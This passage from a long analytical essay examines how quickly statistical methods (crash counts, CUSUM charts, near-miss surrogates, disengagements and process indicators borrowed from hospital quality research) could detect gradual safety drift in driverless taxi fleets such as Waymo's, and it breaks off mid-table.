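Some rear-end crashes do reflect the car's decisions, however. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. If the cars began to brake without good reason more often, they would probably be hit from behind more often while moving or giving way. Such crashes make up 19 of the 78, or 24 percent. A 20 percent rise in them would raise the total by about 5 percent, which an analyst could detect after about 3,400 crashes. That is far fewer than the 79,000, but still many more than Waymo has had.

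Counting each type of crash separately shortens the wait. To detect the change in left turns, an analyst would need 215 left-turn crashes. These make up 5 percent of the 1.28 crashes per million miles, so collecting 215 would take 3.4 billion miles, or about 17 years instead of 300 at Waymo's rate of driving. But an analyst who doesn't know in advance which manoeuvre will drift has to watch them all. Twenty tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, will produce one false alarm on average even if nothing has changed. Making each test strict enough to prevent this raises the requirement from 215 crashes to about 410.

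### A slow rise

Gradual drift adds another delay, because there is almost nothing to detect at first. Suppose a fleet has L crashes a month and its crash rate then rises steadily by a fraction g of the original rate each month. After T months, the number of extra crashes is

$$\text{extra crashes} = \int_0^T L\,g\,t\,dt = \frac{L\,g\,T^2}{2}$$

Over the same period, chance variation has a standard deviation of about √(LT). The drift becomes detectable when the extra crashes reach z standard deviations:

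$$\frac{L\,g\,T^2}{2} = z\sqrt{LT}$$

Solving for T gives

$$T \approx \left(\frac{2z}{g\sqrt{L}}\right)^{2/3}$$

A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month at 1.28 crashes per million miles has 12.8 crashes a month. If its crash rate rises by 1 percent of its starting level each month and z is 2.8 (the sum of 1.96 and 0.84), the increase takes about 29 months to detect. By then the crash rate is 29 percent above its starting level, and the fleet has had about 54 more crashes than it would have had at the starting rate.

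Slower drift causes more extra crashes before it is detected, because it takes longer to detect. A drift of 0.5 percent a month takes about 46 months to detect and causes 68 extra crashes in that time, while a drift of 2 percent a month takes about 18 months and causes 43.

Counting more frequent events shortens the delay, but less than proportionally. Infobae reports 797 federally recorded Waymo crashes in six months, or about 133 a month. At that frequency, a 1 percent monthly rise would take about 13 months to detect. With 10,000 events a month, it would take about 3 months. That is about 800 times as many events as the original 12.8 crashes a month, but the delay is still about one-ninth as long.

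This is because T shrinks with the cube root of L. After a sudden jump, detection is 800 times faster if events are 800 times as frequent. During a slow rise, detection also takes time because the drift has to grow, and more data cannot make it grow faster.

A ninefold gain is still valuable, because after 3 months the crash rate is only 3 percent above its starting level and the fleet can expect less than one extra crash, compared with 54 after 29 months. This comparison assumes that the frequent events increase in proportion to crashes. If they increase more slowly, or for unrelated reasons, much of the advantage disappears.

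### Cumulative-sum charts

An analyst doesn't know when drift will start, so they have to keep checking. If they repeat the same test every month, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, a fleet that hasn't changed will trigger one about every 20 months. But if they wait to collect 215 crashes before testing, a rise that begins halfway through will be mixed with older, normal data.

The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, avoids this by keeping a running total. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for checking the quality of factory goods. For crash counts, the rule is

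$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + X_t - k)$$

Here X_t is the number of crashes in month t, S starts at zero, and k is an allowance somewhere between the normal count and the count the analyst wants to detect. The analyst raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The best allowance for telling an average of λ₀ from a higher average of λ₁ is

$$k = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}{\ln(\lambda_1 / \lambda_0)}$$

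For a fleet with 12.8 crashes a month, a 20 percent rise means 15.36 a month, and k is about 14. If the next five months bring 12, 15, 17, 13 and 18 crashes, the running total goes to 0, 1, 4, 3 and 7. None of these counts is remarkable alone, but together they begin to suggest a rise. Because the total never falls below zero, a long run of good months can't offset a later bad one.

If the fleet's mileage changes from month to month, the analyst can subtract 1.4 crashes for every million miles driven instead of a fixed 14.

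The threshold sets the balance between detection delay and false alarms. For this fleet, approximate averages are:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay after a sudden 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 years | 5 to 6 months |
| 15 | 10 years | 10 months |
| 25 | 60 years | 18 months |

Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest makes false alarms about 30 times rarer but only triples the delay. The longer delay is worth accepting if each alarm means taking cars off the road, but not if it only means that an engineer spends an afternoon reading crash reports.

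CUSUM detects slow drift less well. If the crash rate rises by 1 percent a month, the average monthly count stays below 14 for the first nine months, so the running total doesn't tend to grow. With a threshold of 15, the alarm would take about two years by a rough calculation. With a smaller allowance, CUSUM would respond to smaller rises, but it would need a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. CUSUM also can't correct for dilution, because it uses the same counts as any other test.

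### Other delays

The calculations so far assume that an analyst learns of each crash at once. In reality, several other delays come on top.

An unsafe decision doesn't always lead to harm, and when it does, the harm may come later. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that drove onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right lane. For more than two minutes, vehicles drove around it safely, four in all. The driver of a fifth, trying to do the same, hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If that driver had arrived a little later or steered a little differently, the same decision would not have appeared in the crash data.

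After a crash, companies have to learn what happened and report it, and they sometimes update the report later. An injury discovered late, for example, can move a crash into a more serious category. Crash counts are therefore least reliable for the most recent months, which are also the months in which new drift would appear.

Publication takes even longer, and for the IIHS study it took 19 months. Waymo's September 2026 update covers driving only through the end of June, so the newest data were about three months old and the oldest data it added were almost six months old.

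These delays add up. Suppose Waymo's crash rate had risen by 20 percent on April 1, 2026. The fleet would have driven the necessary 168 million miles by early February 2027. On its present schedule, Waymo would publish the figures for that quarter in late June, almost 15 months after the change. By then the fleet would have driven about 250 million miles and had about 64 more crashes than at the old rate. Waymo could act sooner because it has its own data, but an outside analyst would have to wait for the published figures.

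### Mixed software versions

Pooling software versions, as most of Waymo's research does, can hide drift just as combining many manoeuvres can. If a new version drives 10 percent of a fleet's miles and crashes 20 percent more often than the old one, the fleet's crash count rises by 2 percent, and detecting that takes about 20,000 crashes.

Comparing the new version directly with the rest of the fleet would take about 187 million miles of driving on the new version, enough to expect about 240 crashes. If the new version drove 10 percent of Waymo's miles, that would take about nine years, and the company would replace it long before then. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) describes a related difficulty, which is that a fatal crash may force a redesign, and the earlier data on fatal crashes may then no longer apply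 to the redesigned car.

Public data don't allow even this comparison. The 648 crashes in Jang's study, from June 2025 to April 2026, carry only three software labels after Jang corrected for different spellings, and about 99 percent of the crashes have the same one, "5th Generation ADS Version 10". That label probably covers many updates, so a gradual change across them could happen without the label changing. Jang treats every software release as a possible change in risk and notes that insurers with mileage and claims for each update would see much more.

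Also splitting the data by city and quarter makes the counts even smaller. The largest group, the main version in Phoenix in a single quarter, has only a few dozen crashes. By the formula for a sudden rise, 39 crashes are enough to detect a 50 percent increase, but not a much smaller one.

Insurers have long used *credibility weights* to handle sparse data. They estimate a city's crash rate by averaging its own record with the combined record of all the cities, and they give the city's own record more weight when it contains more information. In Jang's calculation, Phoenix's record of 134 crashes gets a weight of only 0.46, and Austin's record of 74 crashes gets 0.12. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles and the four cities together had 5.59, so the weighted estimate for Phoenix is 4.37.

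This weighting makes sense for setting a price, because it stops insurers from overreacting to a few lucky or unlucky months, but it also makes drift slower to detect. If Phoenix's crash rate began to rise, the weighted estimate would show less than half of the increase until the city had a longer record.

The mileage in such calculations is also uncertain. Jang used Waymo's published totals to estimate it at 100 to 130 million miles. The top of that range is 30 percent above the bottom, so an estimate that moved within it from one period to the next could by itself create or hide a 20 percent change in the crash rate.

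## Whether near misses give earlier and reliable warning

People who find crash counts too slow usually propose counting near misses. In the 1980s, US highway officials published guidelines for observers who watched traffic and recorded near misses, and sensors can now record them across a whole fleet. Near misses happen more often than crashes, so counting them can give an earlier warning, but only if they rise when crashes rise. The evidence for that link is fairly good for human drivers. It is weaker for a machine whose way of making decisions is changing, because the change can also alter how often a near miss ends in a crash.

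### What counts as a near miss

*Time to collision*, or TTC, is the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed. For a taxi behind a slower car, it is

$$TTC = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_f - v_l}$$

where v_f is the speed of the taxi and v_l the speed of the car it follows. A taxi 55 feet behind, driving at 44 feet per second (30 miles per hour) while the car ahead does 22, has a TTC of 2.5 seconds. Analysts commonly set the danger line somewhere between 1.5 and 3 seconds, according to Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*.

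*Hard braking* is any deceleration above a chosen threshold. To avoid a collision, the taxi has to brake at a rate of at least

$$\text{braking needed} = \frac{(v_f - v_l)^2}{2 \times \text{gap}}$$

and this depends heavily on when it starts:

| Taxi starts to brake | Gap by then | TTC by then | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 55 feet | 2.5 seconds | 0.14 g |
| After 1.5 seconds | 22 feet | 1.0 second | 0.34 g |
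| After 2 seconds | 11 feet | 0.5 seconds | 0.68 g |

With a threshold of 0.6 g, only the last case counts as hard braking, although a time to collision (TTC) of 1 second is already dangerous by the usual standard. Hard braking can be detected from a car's own speed record alone, but calculating TTC also requires the position and speed of the other vehicle.

TTC also fails to detect some risks. If the taxi follows ten feet behind another car at exactly the same speed, TTC is infinite, and the taxi looks safe until the car ahead brakes.

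Where two paths cross, analysts use *post-encroachment time*, or PET. This is the time between the moment one road user leaves the crossing point and the moment the other reaches it:

$$PET = t_{\text{second arrives}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

Suppose a taxi turning left needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. A 6.0-second gap in traffic leaves a post-encroachment time (PET) of 2.0 seconds, and a 5.4-second gap leaves 1.4. The drift in the invented fleet, whose break-even gap shrank by 0.6 seconds over a year, would therefore appear as a shorter PET, unless oncoming drivers slowed down and arrived 0.6 seconds later.

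A computer can calculate all of these from real or simulated vehicle paths. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, developed prototype software that finds near misses in simulated traffic, so engineers can assess a road design before anyone builds it.

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to human driving, usually in a test car with a safety driver behind the wheel. Whether one happens depends on a person's judgement as well as on the car.

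### From near misses to expected crashes

The simplest conversion assumes a fixed ratio:

$$\text{expected crashes} = \text{near misses now} \times \frac{\text{past crashes}}{\text{past near misses}}$$

If a fleet has had one crash for every 1,000 hard brakings and brakes hard 1,200 times in the next million miles, the expected number of crashes in those miles is 1.2.

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes is only valid for the definitions that produced it. The 100-Car Study, which recorded everyday driving in the United States, had 11 near-crashes for every crash. A much larger successor, SHRP 2, had fewer than two (2,705 near-crashes and 1,549 crashes, according to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*). The two studies used different rules to find events in their recordings, which probably explains much of the difference.

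*Extreme value theory* can estimate how often crashes will occur from near misses without assuming a fixed ratio between the two. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. For traffic, analysts record how close each encounter came to contact and extrapolate from the closest encounters to the point of contact.

One version looks only at encounters with a PET below some threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and records the shortfall y = u − PET. The theory says that for extreme enough encounters the shortfalls approximately follow the curve

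$$P(\text{shortfall} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ describes how large the shortfalls typically are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly shortfalls become rarer as they get larger. When ξ is zero, the curve becomes e^(−y/σ). The vehicles touch when the shortfall reaches the full 1.5 seconds.

If σ is 0.20 seconds and ξ is zero, about one close encounter in 1,800 ends in contact. If drift then raises σ to 0.22 because the taxis leave slightly less time to spare in their closest turns, contact becomes about twice as likely, at one in 910, even if the number of close encounters stays the same. An estimate that assumes a fixed ratio of contacts to close encounters would not show this increase.

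If the fleet has 1,000 close encounters per million miles, an analyst can reliably detect the change in σ after about 0.8 million miles. Detecting the doubled crash rate from crashes alone would take about 20 million miles.

But the result depends on the shape of the curve where there are hardly any data. With σ at 0.20, the estimate falls from one contact in 1,800 to one in a million if ξ is −0.1, and rises to one in 270 if ξ is +0.1. With only a few hundred encounters, an analyst would struggle to tell these shapes apart, so the method is better at showing that margins have narrowed than at predicting how many crashes will follow.

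The extrapolation also assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme value methods to the 100-Car data and reported a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which a car almost ran into the vehicle ahead. The drivers' reactions may explain this discrepancy.

### The 100-Car evidence

*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used recordings from 100 cars that carried cameras and motion sensors for about a year. Software flagged moments such as braking at 0.6 g or more, or at 0.5 g with a time to collision of 4 seconds or less. Analysts viewed more than 110,000 of these moments and identified 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes with complete recordings.

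Police recorded only 12 of the 69 crashes, and only five involved an injury or an airbag deployment. The study is therefore mainly evidence about minor crashes.

The study examined whether near-crashes and crashes have similar causes and whether they occur together. It found no contributing factor, such as drowsiness or bad weather, that was present only in crashes. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23 percent higher expected number of crashes. This is probably the study's most relevant result for drift, because drivers differ in how they make decisions, much as versions of a system might. However, it compares different people and does not follow one person whose driving changed.

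Crashes and near-crashes differed mainly in how drivers reacted in the last moments. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes for which the researchers recorded a response, but did nothing in nine of 14 crashes. This is partly true by definition, since a near-crash requires somebody to swerve or brake. But if an autonomous car slowly becomes worse at noticing stopped vehicles, some of the resulting crashes will have no near misses before them, because the car never tries to avoid the collision.

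Guo and colleagues also tested what happens to estimates of risk when near-crashes are added to crashes. They used the *odds ratio*, which compares how common a hazard is in events with how common it is in ordinary driving. If A crashes happened with the hazard and B without it, and C and D are the matching numbers of ordinary driving samples, then

$$OR = \frac{A \times D}{B \times C}$$

Now suppose there are λ₁ near-crashes per crash with the hazard and λ₀ without it. Adding the near-crashes changes the odds ratio to

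$$OR' = OR \times \frac{1 + \lambda_1}{1 + \lambda_0}$$

If λ₁ and λ₀ are equal, nothing changes except that the estimate becomes more precise. In the 100-Car data they were unequal for every hazard that the team tested in this way:

| Hazard | Odds ratio, crashes only | Odds ratio, near-crashes added | Near-crashes per crash (with hazard / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 | 4.32 | 6.9 / 12.1 |
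| Complex distraction | 5.58 | 4.29 | 8.4 / 11.2 |
| Wet, icy or dirty road | 3.11 | 1.56 | 5.9 / 12.8 |
| Bad weather | 1.79 | 1.12 | 6.9 / 11.6 |
| Poor light | 1.40 | 1.21 | 10.0 / 11.7 |

*Odds ratios from Guo and colleagues. The last column follows from their counts.*

Hazards make close calls more likely, and they also seem to make a close call more likely to end in a crash. A count of near-crashes reflects only the first effect, so it understates the danger. Guo and colleagues consider this tolerable because the error was always in that direction. A hazard that looks dangerous with near-crashes included is probably at least as dangerous as it looks.

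That reasoning works well for a researcher looking for risk factors. For someone watching for drift it is less comforting, since an understated rise takes longer to detect. If near misses are n times as frequent as crashes but rise by only a fraction a of the percentage by which crashes rise, then for small changes

$$\text{gain in speed} \approx n \times a^2$$

When there are 11 near-crashes per crash, counting near-crashes reveals a sudden change almost three times sooner than counting crashes, even if near-crashes rise by only half the percentage that crashes do. If their percentage rise is less than about three-tenths that of crashes, counting crashes is quicker. Slippery roads, for example, roughly tripled the odds of a crash but raised the odds of a near-crash by only 44 percent, about a fifth as much.

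The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also varied by type of event. Coming up behind a slower vehicle travelling at a steady speed led to 155 near-crashes and no crashes. Losing control at excessive speed led to two near-crashes and five crashes. A fleet that gradually drove faster might therefore add more loss-of-control crashes than near-crashes, and a near-crash total made up mostly of encounters with slower vehicles would barely change.

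### Severity, and hard braking on the road network

Near-crashes may be better surrogates for crashes if analysts separate the serious ones. Guo and two colleagues at Virginia Tech returned to the question in *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026). Reviewers rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2, and the researchers compared them with crashes of different severity and with ordinary driving. They concluded that near-crashes are useful for modelling events of high and moderate severity, but that whether they are valid surrogates for extreme crashes needs more work.

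This is an awkward gap, because extreme crashes are so rare that people most need a substitute for counting them.

Hard braking provides data on many more roads than crashes do. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. The team, mostly at Google, used crash data from the previous ten years and hard-braking data from cars using Android Auto for navigation. Hard braking was recorded on 18 times as many segments as crashes were.

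The researchers then fitted a *negative binomial* model, a standard regression for counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows, adjusting for traffic, road type, ramps and lanes. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. The association was statistically significant in both, but its size differed greatly. The coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, twice the hard-braking rate goes with 17 percent more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4 percent more in California.

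The study is good evidence that hard braking can help find dangerous places, even where few crashes have happened yet. It offers little support for a fixed rate for converting hard braking into crashes, since a rate fitted in Virginia would be badly wrong in California, even with the same phones and the same definition of hard braking.

The study also does not test whether hard braking reveals drift, because it compares places and the drivers were human. Li and colleagues also point out that their braking data were recent while the crashes went back years, which limits the result to things that stay fairly stable, such as road layout and local driving habits. A bad freeway merge causes both hard braking and crashes whoever is driving, so the result does not show whether the two also change together when the driver changes.

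### When drift changes the ratio

Any change in the crash rate is the product of two others:

$$\frac{\text{crash rate now}}{\text{crash rate before}} = \frac{\text{near misses now}}{\text{near misses before}} \times \frac{\text{crashes per near miss now}}{\text{crashes per near miss before}}$$

A near-miss count is a reliable guide to crashes only if the number of crashes per near miss stays roughly constant. But analysts estimate this ratio from a system's past behaviour, so the estimate reflects how the system made decisions before it drifted.

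Suppose a taxi company wants a smoother ride. Over several updates, its engineers teach the cars to ignore plastic bags and to slow down gently when a light far ahead turns red. The same updates also let the cars follow more closely and turn into shorter gaps. With invented numbers per million miles:

| | January | September |
|---|---|---|
| Needless hard brakings, 1 crash in 4,000 | 800 | 200 |
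| Hard brakings after a narrow margin, 1 crash in 250 | 200 | 300 |
| All hard brakings | 1,000 | 500 |
| Crashes | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Hard brakings per crash | 1,000 | 400 |

By September, hard braking has halved since January, an improvement passengers would notice, but crashes have risen by 25 percent. An analyst using January's ratio of crashes to hard braking would predict 0.5 crashes per million miles in September, when the true figure is 1.25.

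Neither kind of braking has become more dangerous. The ratio changed because the mix of the two kinds changed, which makes the error easy to miss. The company would need about 141 million miles of driving to notice it from crashes alone.

The simple count is still partly defensible here. A fall of one half shows up within a few tens of thousands of miles, so a monitor that looks for change in either direction would raise an alarm almost at once. The alarm would correctly indicate that either the fleet's driving or its streets had changed. But engineers who were trying to reduce hard braking might easily mistake the fall for an improvement and investigate no further.

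A company could also produce such a fall deliberately. If a regulator counted decelerations above 0.6 g, engineers could limit most braking to 0.55 g. The count would fall, but the cars would stop closer to whatever was in front of them. An outside analyst who had only the count could not tell this from safer driving.

### Why falling disengagements do not prove safety

Disengagements have the same weakness, and some also depend on a human supervisor's judgment. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, distinguish passive disengagements, in which the car detects a problem and hands over control, from active ones, in which the driver takes over although the car has detected no problem. Some drivers take over needlessly because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic. At other times neither the driver nor the car detects a dangerous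 situation, and luck prevents a crash.

The driver's own behaviour can drift too. As the car improves, drivers may pay less attention or trust it more, so they step in less often when they should. The following numbers, again invented, are for 10,000 miles:

| | Early testing | Later testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 10 | 12 |
| Caught by a takeover | 8 | 6 |
| Needless takeovers | 4 | 1 |
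| All disengagements | 12 | 7 |
| Dangerous situations nobody caught | 2 | 6 |

Disengagements have fallen by 42 percent. The car has become somewhat worse, and the number of dangerous situations that nobody caught has tripled.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted *software reliability growth models* to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. These models project how often a system will fail as its developers correct faults. The forecasts were useful for planning road tests, but the researchers reject them as evidence of safety.

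Besides citing the noise from human supervision, they object that a downward trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. The most important forecast is for the newest software, but it rests almost entirely on data from older versions. If the latest update made the car much more dangerous, the model would keep predicting improvement until failures began to arrive sooner than expected. Extrapolation is therefore a poor way to detect drift, because it assumes that the past trend will continue, which is what a drift monitor has to test.

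Zhao and colleagues still describe many disengagements as near misses that can expose flaws before anyone is hurt. They also think a forecast could be one input to a wider statistical argument if analysts first removed needless takeovers from the logs and added the dangerous situations that drivers missed. Researchers would then have to show that the model is reliable at the high levels of confidence that safety claims need, which they have rarely checked.

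### How defenders would repair the link

Supporters of near-miss measures accept that a single count can mislead, so they recommend watching several at once. In the smooth-ride example, hard braking falls while short TTCs and PETs become more common. Such opposite movements are a warning that the old ratio no longer holds.

Lu and colleagues' results support using more than one measure. They compared six on 85 rear-end conflicts from the 100-Car data, and none did well on all four criteria of accuracy, timeliness, robustness and computing time. Time to collision (TTC) was the quickest to compute but performed poorly on timeliness and robustness. Its threshold had to be slightly above 4 seconds, well outside the usual range, to catch every high-risk event. The most robust measure, which models the risk around a vehicle as a field, took the longest to compute.

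Several measures can still miss the same problem. All six concern conflicts with a vehicle ahead or behind, so they would be little help in detecting that a taxi had begun to turn too close to pedestrians.

Another repair is to weight each near miss by its severity. The weight should be the chance that such an event ends in a crash:

$$\text{weighted count} = \sum_i w_i \times n_i$$

where n_i is the number of near misses of kind i and w_i is their weight. For the two freeway braking events described earlier, the weights would be zero and about 0.14. In the smooth-ride example, weights of 1/4,000 and 1/250 give 1.00 in January and 1.25 in September, which matches the rise in crashes. An analyst could detect the increase after about half a million miles, compared with 141 million for crashes.

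The right weights for near misses are hard to find. A rating scale can at least make the sorting consistent. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, sets out four levels based on relative speed, time to collision and type of conflict, with some room for judgement. It reports that raters agreed more often when they had training and reference materials. But agreement among raters doesn't show how often each level leads to a crash. Weights taken from human drivers may also be wrong for a car that reacts faster than people do, or fails to react where they would.

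Defenders of near-miss measures therefore propose periodically recalibrating the ratio of near misses to crashes, so that an outdated ratio doesn't mislead analysts indefinitely. A fleet operator might use near misses for monthly alarms and check once a year whether they still predict its crashes.

Recalibrating the ratio of crashes to near misses, however, requires waiting for enough crashes. Near misses are so numerous that nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the crash count. Detecting a 20 percent change in crashes per near miss therefore takes as many crashes as detecting a 20 percent rise in the crash rate. At its present mileage and the crash rate in the IIHS study, Waymo would have about 256 crashes a year. Comparing one year with the next, it could reliably detect a change in the ratio of about 26 percent or more. Smaller changes would take longer to confirm, and until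 then the monthly alarms would still be based on the old ratio.

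## The case for measuring decisions, and whether they track harm

A near miss depends on both what the taxi did and how other drivers reacted. Supporters of process measures would rather record the taxi's choice, such as whether it turned into a 5-second gap, regardless of what happened next. The oldest version of this argument comes from hospitals, where patients sometimes die after excellent treatment and recover after poor treatment, so a death rate is an unreliable guide to how well the staff did their work.

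### Structure, process and outcome

In 1966 Avedis Donabedian sorted evidence about the quality of medical care into three kinds. *Structure* is what a hospital has, *process* is what its staff do, and *outcome* is what happens to the patients. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from surgery. The hospital has a protocol for antibiotics (structure), the staff follow it (process), and the wound doesn't become infected (outcome). For the taxis, the sensors are structure, the gaps they accept are process, and the crashes are outcome.

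Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of medical care, but he thought that process could be more relevant to whether doctors practise medicine properly. In 1974, however, a US Institute of Medicine committee concluded that quality should be judged by results. One member, Mildred Morehead, wrote a dissent warning that this would hold back efforts to improve practice.

McAuliffe (1979), in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, reviewed the dispute and found the case for outcome measures weaker than it looked. In one study of 34 US hospitals, the type of operation and the patients' physical condition accounted for 74 percent of the variation in surgical death rates, which left little for the quality of care to explain. But he thought nobody had properly tested process measures either.

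### Two imaginary hospitals

The best-known argument for process measures is a calculation about heart attacks. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) used four treatments that trials had shown to save lives: aspirin, drugs that dissolve blood clots, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. They estimated that 30 percent of patients would die without any of these treatments and 14 percent if every suitable patient received them.

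Mant and Hicks then imagined two hospitals, A and B, each with 450 heart-attack patients a year. The hospitals serve identical populations, diagnose heart attacks in the same way and differ only in treatment. Hospital A uses none of the four treatments, and 30 percent of its patients die. Hospital B uses them to some extent, and fewer of its patients die. They asked how much data an analyst would need to detect the difference in death rates, with the usual 80 percent power and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

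| Death rate in B (30% in A) | Use of the treatments in B | Time needed with death records | Time needed with treatment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | about 6% | 73 years | 4 months |
| 25% | 31% | 3 years | about 3 weeks (27 patients per hospital) |
| 21% | about 55% | 1 year | under 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |

*From Mant and Hicks. The 6 and 55 percent follow from their death rates.*

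The top row matters most for gradual drift. A fall in mortality from 30 to 29 percent saves one patient in every hundred. Mant and Hicks considered that clinically important, but detecting it from deaths would take longer than a working lifetime.

The standard formula for comparing two percentages shows where the difference comes from. If p_A and p_B are the percentages in the two hospitals, written as fractions, the number of patients needed in each is about

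$$n = (z_a + z_b)^2 \times \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

Because the treatments prevent death in only about 16 of every 100 patients, a difference of 6 percentage points in treatment rates produces a difference of about 1 point in death rates. The formula squares the difference, so this reduction alone makes treatment records almost 40 times as informative as death records.

The rest of the advantage comes from the extreme assumption that hospital A never uses the treatments, so its treatment rate doesn't vary by chance. If hospital A instead gave them to half its suitable patients and hospital B to about 56 percent, an analyst would need about 1,000 treatment records from each hospital, or a little over two years of data, to detect the difference. Detecting it from deaths would take about 59 years. Using treatment records would be about 27 times as fast, compared with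 about 220 times in the original example. That is still a very large advantage, and it is probably more typical of a system that drifts away from ordinary practice.

Mant and Hicks also assumed perfect adjustment for how sick the patients were and a very high death rate without treatment, both of which favour deaths as a measure. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, only 11 percent of untreated patients died. At that rate, the four treatments would prevent about 5 deaths per 100 patients instead of 16, and deaths would be an even less sensitive measure.

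Besides being faster, measuring decisions can show what to change. Davies and Crombie (1995) give a hospital example in *Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial published alongside the calculation. If 25 percent of a hospital's heart patients die within 30 days, nobody can say whether that is good or bad without knowing how sick they were. If only 30 percent of eligible patients receive a clot-dissolving drug within six hours, the hospital is doing badly and knows what to change. Similarly, an operator that learns its taxis are turning into shorter gaps knows which behavior to correct, whereas one that sees a rise in crashes still has to investigate the cause.

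Mant returned to the subject in *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) and gave outcomes more credit. Process measures are more sensitive to differences in care, but outcomes matter in themselves and reflect every aspect of care, including a surgeon's skill, which is hard to measure directly. He thought outcome measures were worth improving only where differences in care are likely to cause significant differences in outcome and the outcome is common enough to show them. A sudden doubling of a large fleet's crash rate meets both conditions, while a slow change in left turns meets neither.

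### Testing the assumptions of a safety argument

A published standard for driverless cars includes process measures. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a *safety case* from the developer, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

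A safety case is organized as a tree. The top-level claim is that the car is acceptably safe. Narrower claims below it support that claim, and evidence such as test results is at the bottom. For the taxis, one narrower claim might be that, when they have a clear view, they take no more than 3 percent of gaps shorter than 5 seconds.

A *safety performance indicator* tests such a claim after the cars enter service. It consists of a measurement, a threshold and the claim they test. If the taxis start to take 4 percent of these gaps, the claim is false and the safety case is flawed, even if nobody has crashed. An indicator can also test an assumption about the car's surroundings or equipment. If a safety case assumes that the cars lose sight of an oncoming vehicle in one turn in 10,000, and the fleet's records show one in 500, the developer has underestimated the risk.

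Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) describe the standard's requirements in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Developers may not rely on lagging indicators alone. They must link indicator data to the hardware or software version that produced it, which helps with the problem of crash statistics that pool different versions. When they update the software, they must consider whether the indicators need updating too.

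When they had a clear view, the taxis in the invented fleet took 2 percent of short gaps in January and 4 percent in September. An analyst who knows the January figure needs about 480 such gaps to detect the change, and the taxis meet that many in 60,000 miles. The resulting crashes also doubled, from 0.12 to 0.24 per million miles, but detecting that increase takes about 95 million miles, even if the analyst counts only left-turn crashes. The fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, so the analyst could detect the change in decisions in about three hours, but would need almost six months to detect the change in crashes.

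The advantage is smaller for a slow change, for the same reason as with near misses. Suppose the taxis drive 10 million miles a month, and the number of unsafe turns rises each month by 1 percent of its January level. Detecting the increase takes between five and six months using counts of unsafe turns. It takes more than five years using counts of left-turn crashes, and by then the taxis are making about 64 percent more unsafe turns than in January.

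A fixed threshold can shorten this head start. If the claim allows the taxis to take up to 3 percent of short gaps, the share can rise gradually from 2.0 to 2.9 percent without triggering an alarm. Ratiu and colleagues therefore include trend analysis in their account of how developers should use indicators.

In 2022, Perren and colleagues at Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) proposed using decisions and outcomes together. They concluded, as Kalra and Paddock had, that a fleet can't drive enough miles for deaths alone to show how safe it is.

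They recommended that a regulator record collisions by severity, injuries to passengers, and other harm such as fires. It would also record leading indicators: how close the cars come to other road users, how they accelerate and brake, how often the automated system disengages, and which traffic rules they break. The regulator would compare each fleet with human drivers and with its own past, and would use the collision records to test whether the leading indicators predict collisions.

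### Do better decisions show up as less harm?

Mant and Hicks could treat a missed dose of aspirin as a failure because large randomised trials had already shown that aspirin saves lives. They assumed this link in their calculation and didn't test it. Davies and Crombie warned that process measures are valuable only where research supports the process, and that much of health care lacked such support.

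Even when trials have established a link between a process and an outcome, it can be hard to find in ordinary hospital statistics. Salampessy and colleagues compared 14 outcome indicators, such as deaths and infections, with 10 indicators of structure or process, such as the share of hip-replacement patients who received antibiotics in time. They used publicly reported data from about 78 Dutch hospitals a year between 2011 and 2018. If the structure and process indicators were good proxies for outcomes, hospitals that scored better on them would have had better outcomes.

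| Comparison | Tests | Better process, better outcome | Better process, worse outcome | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
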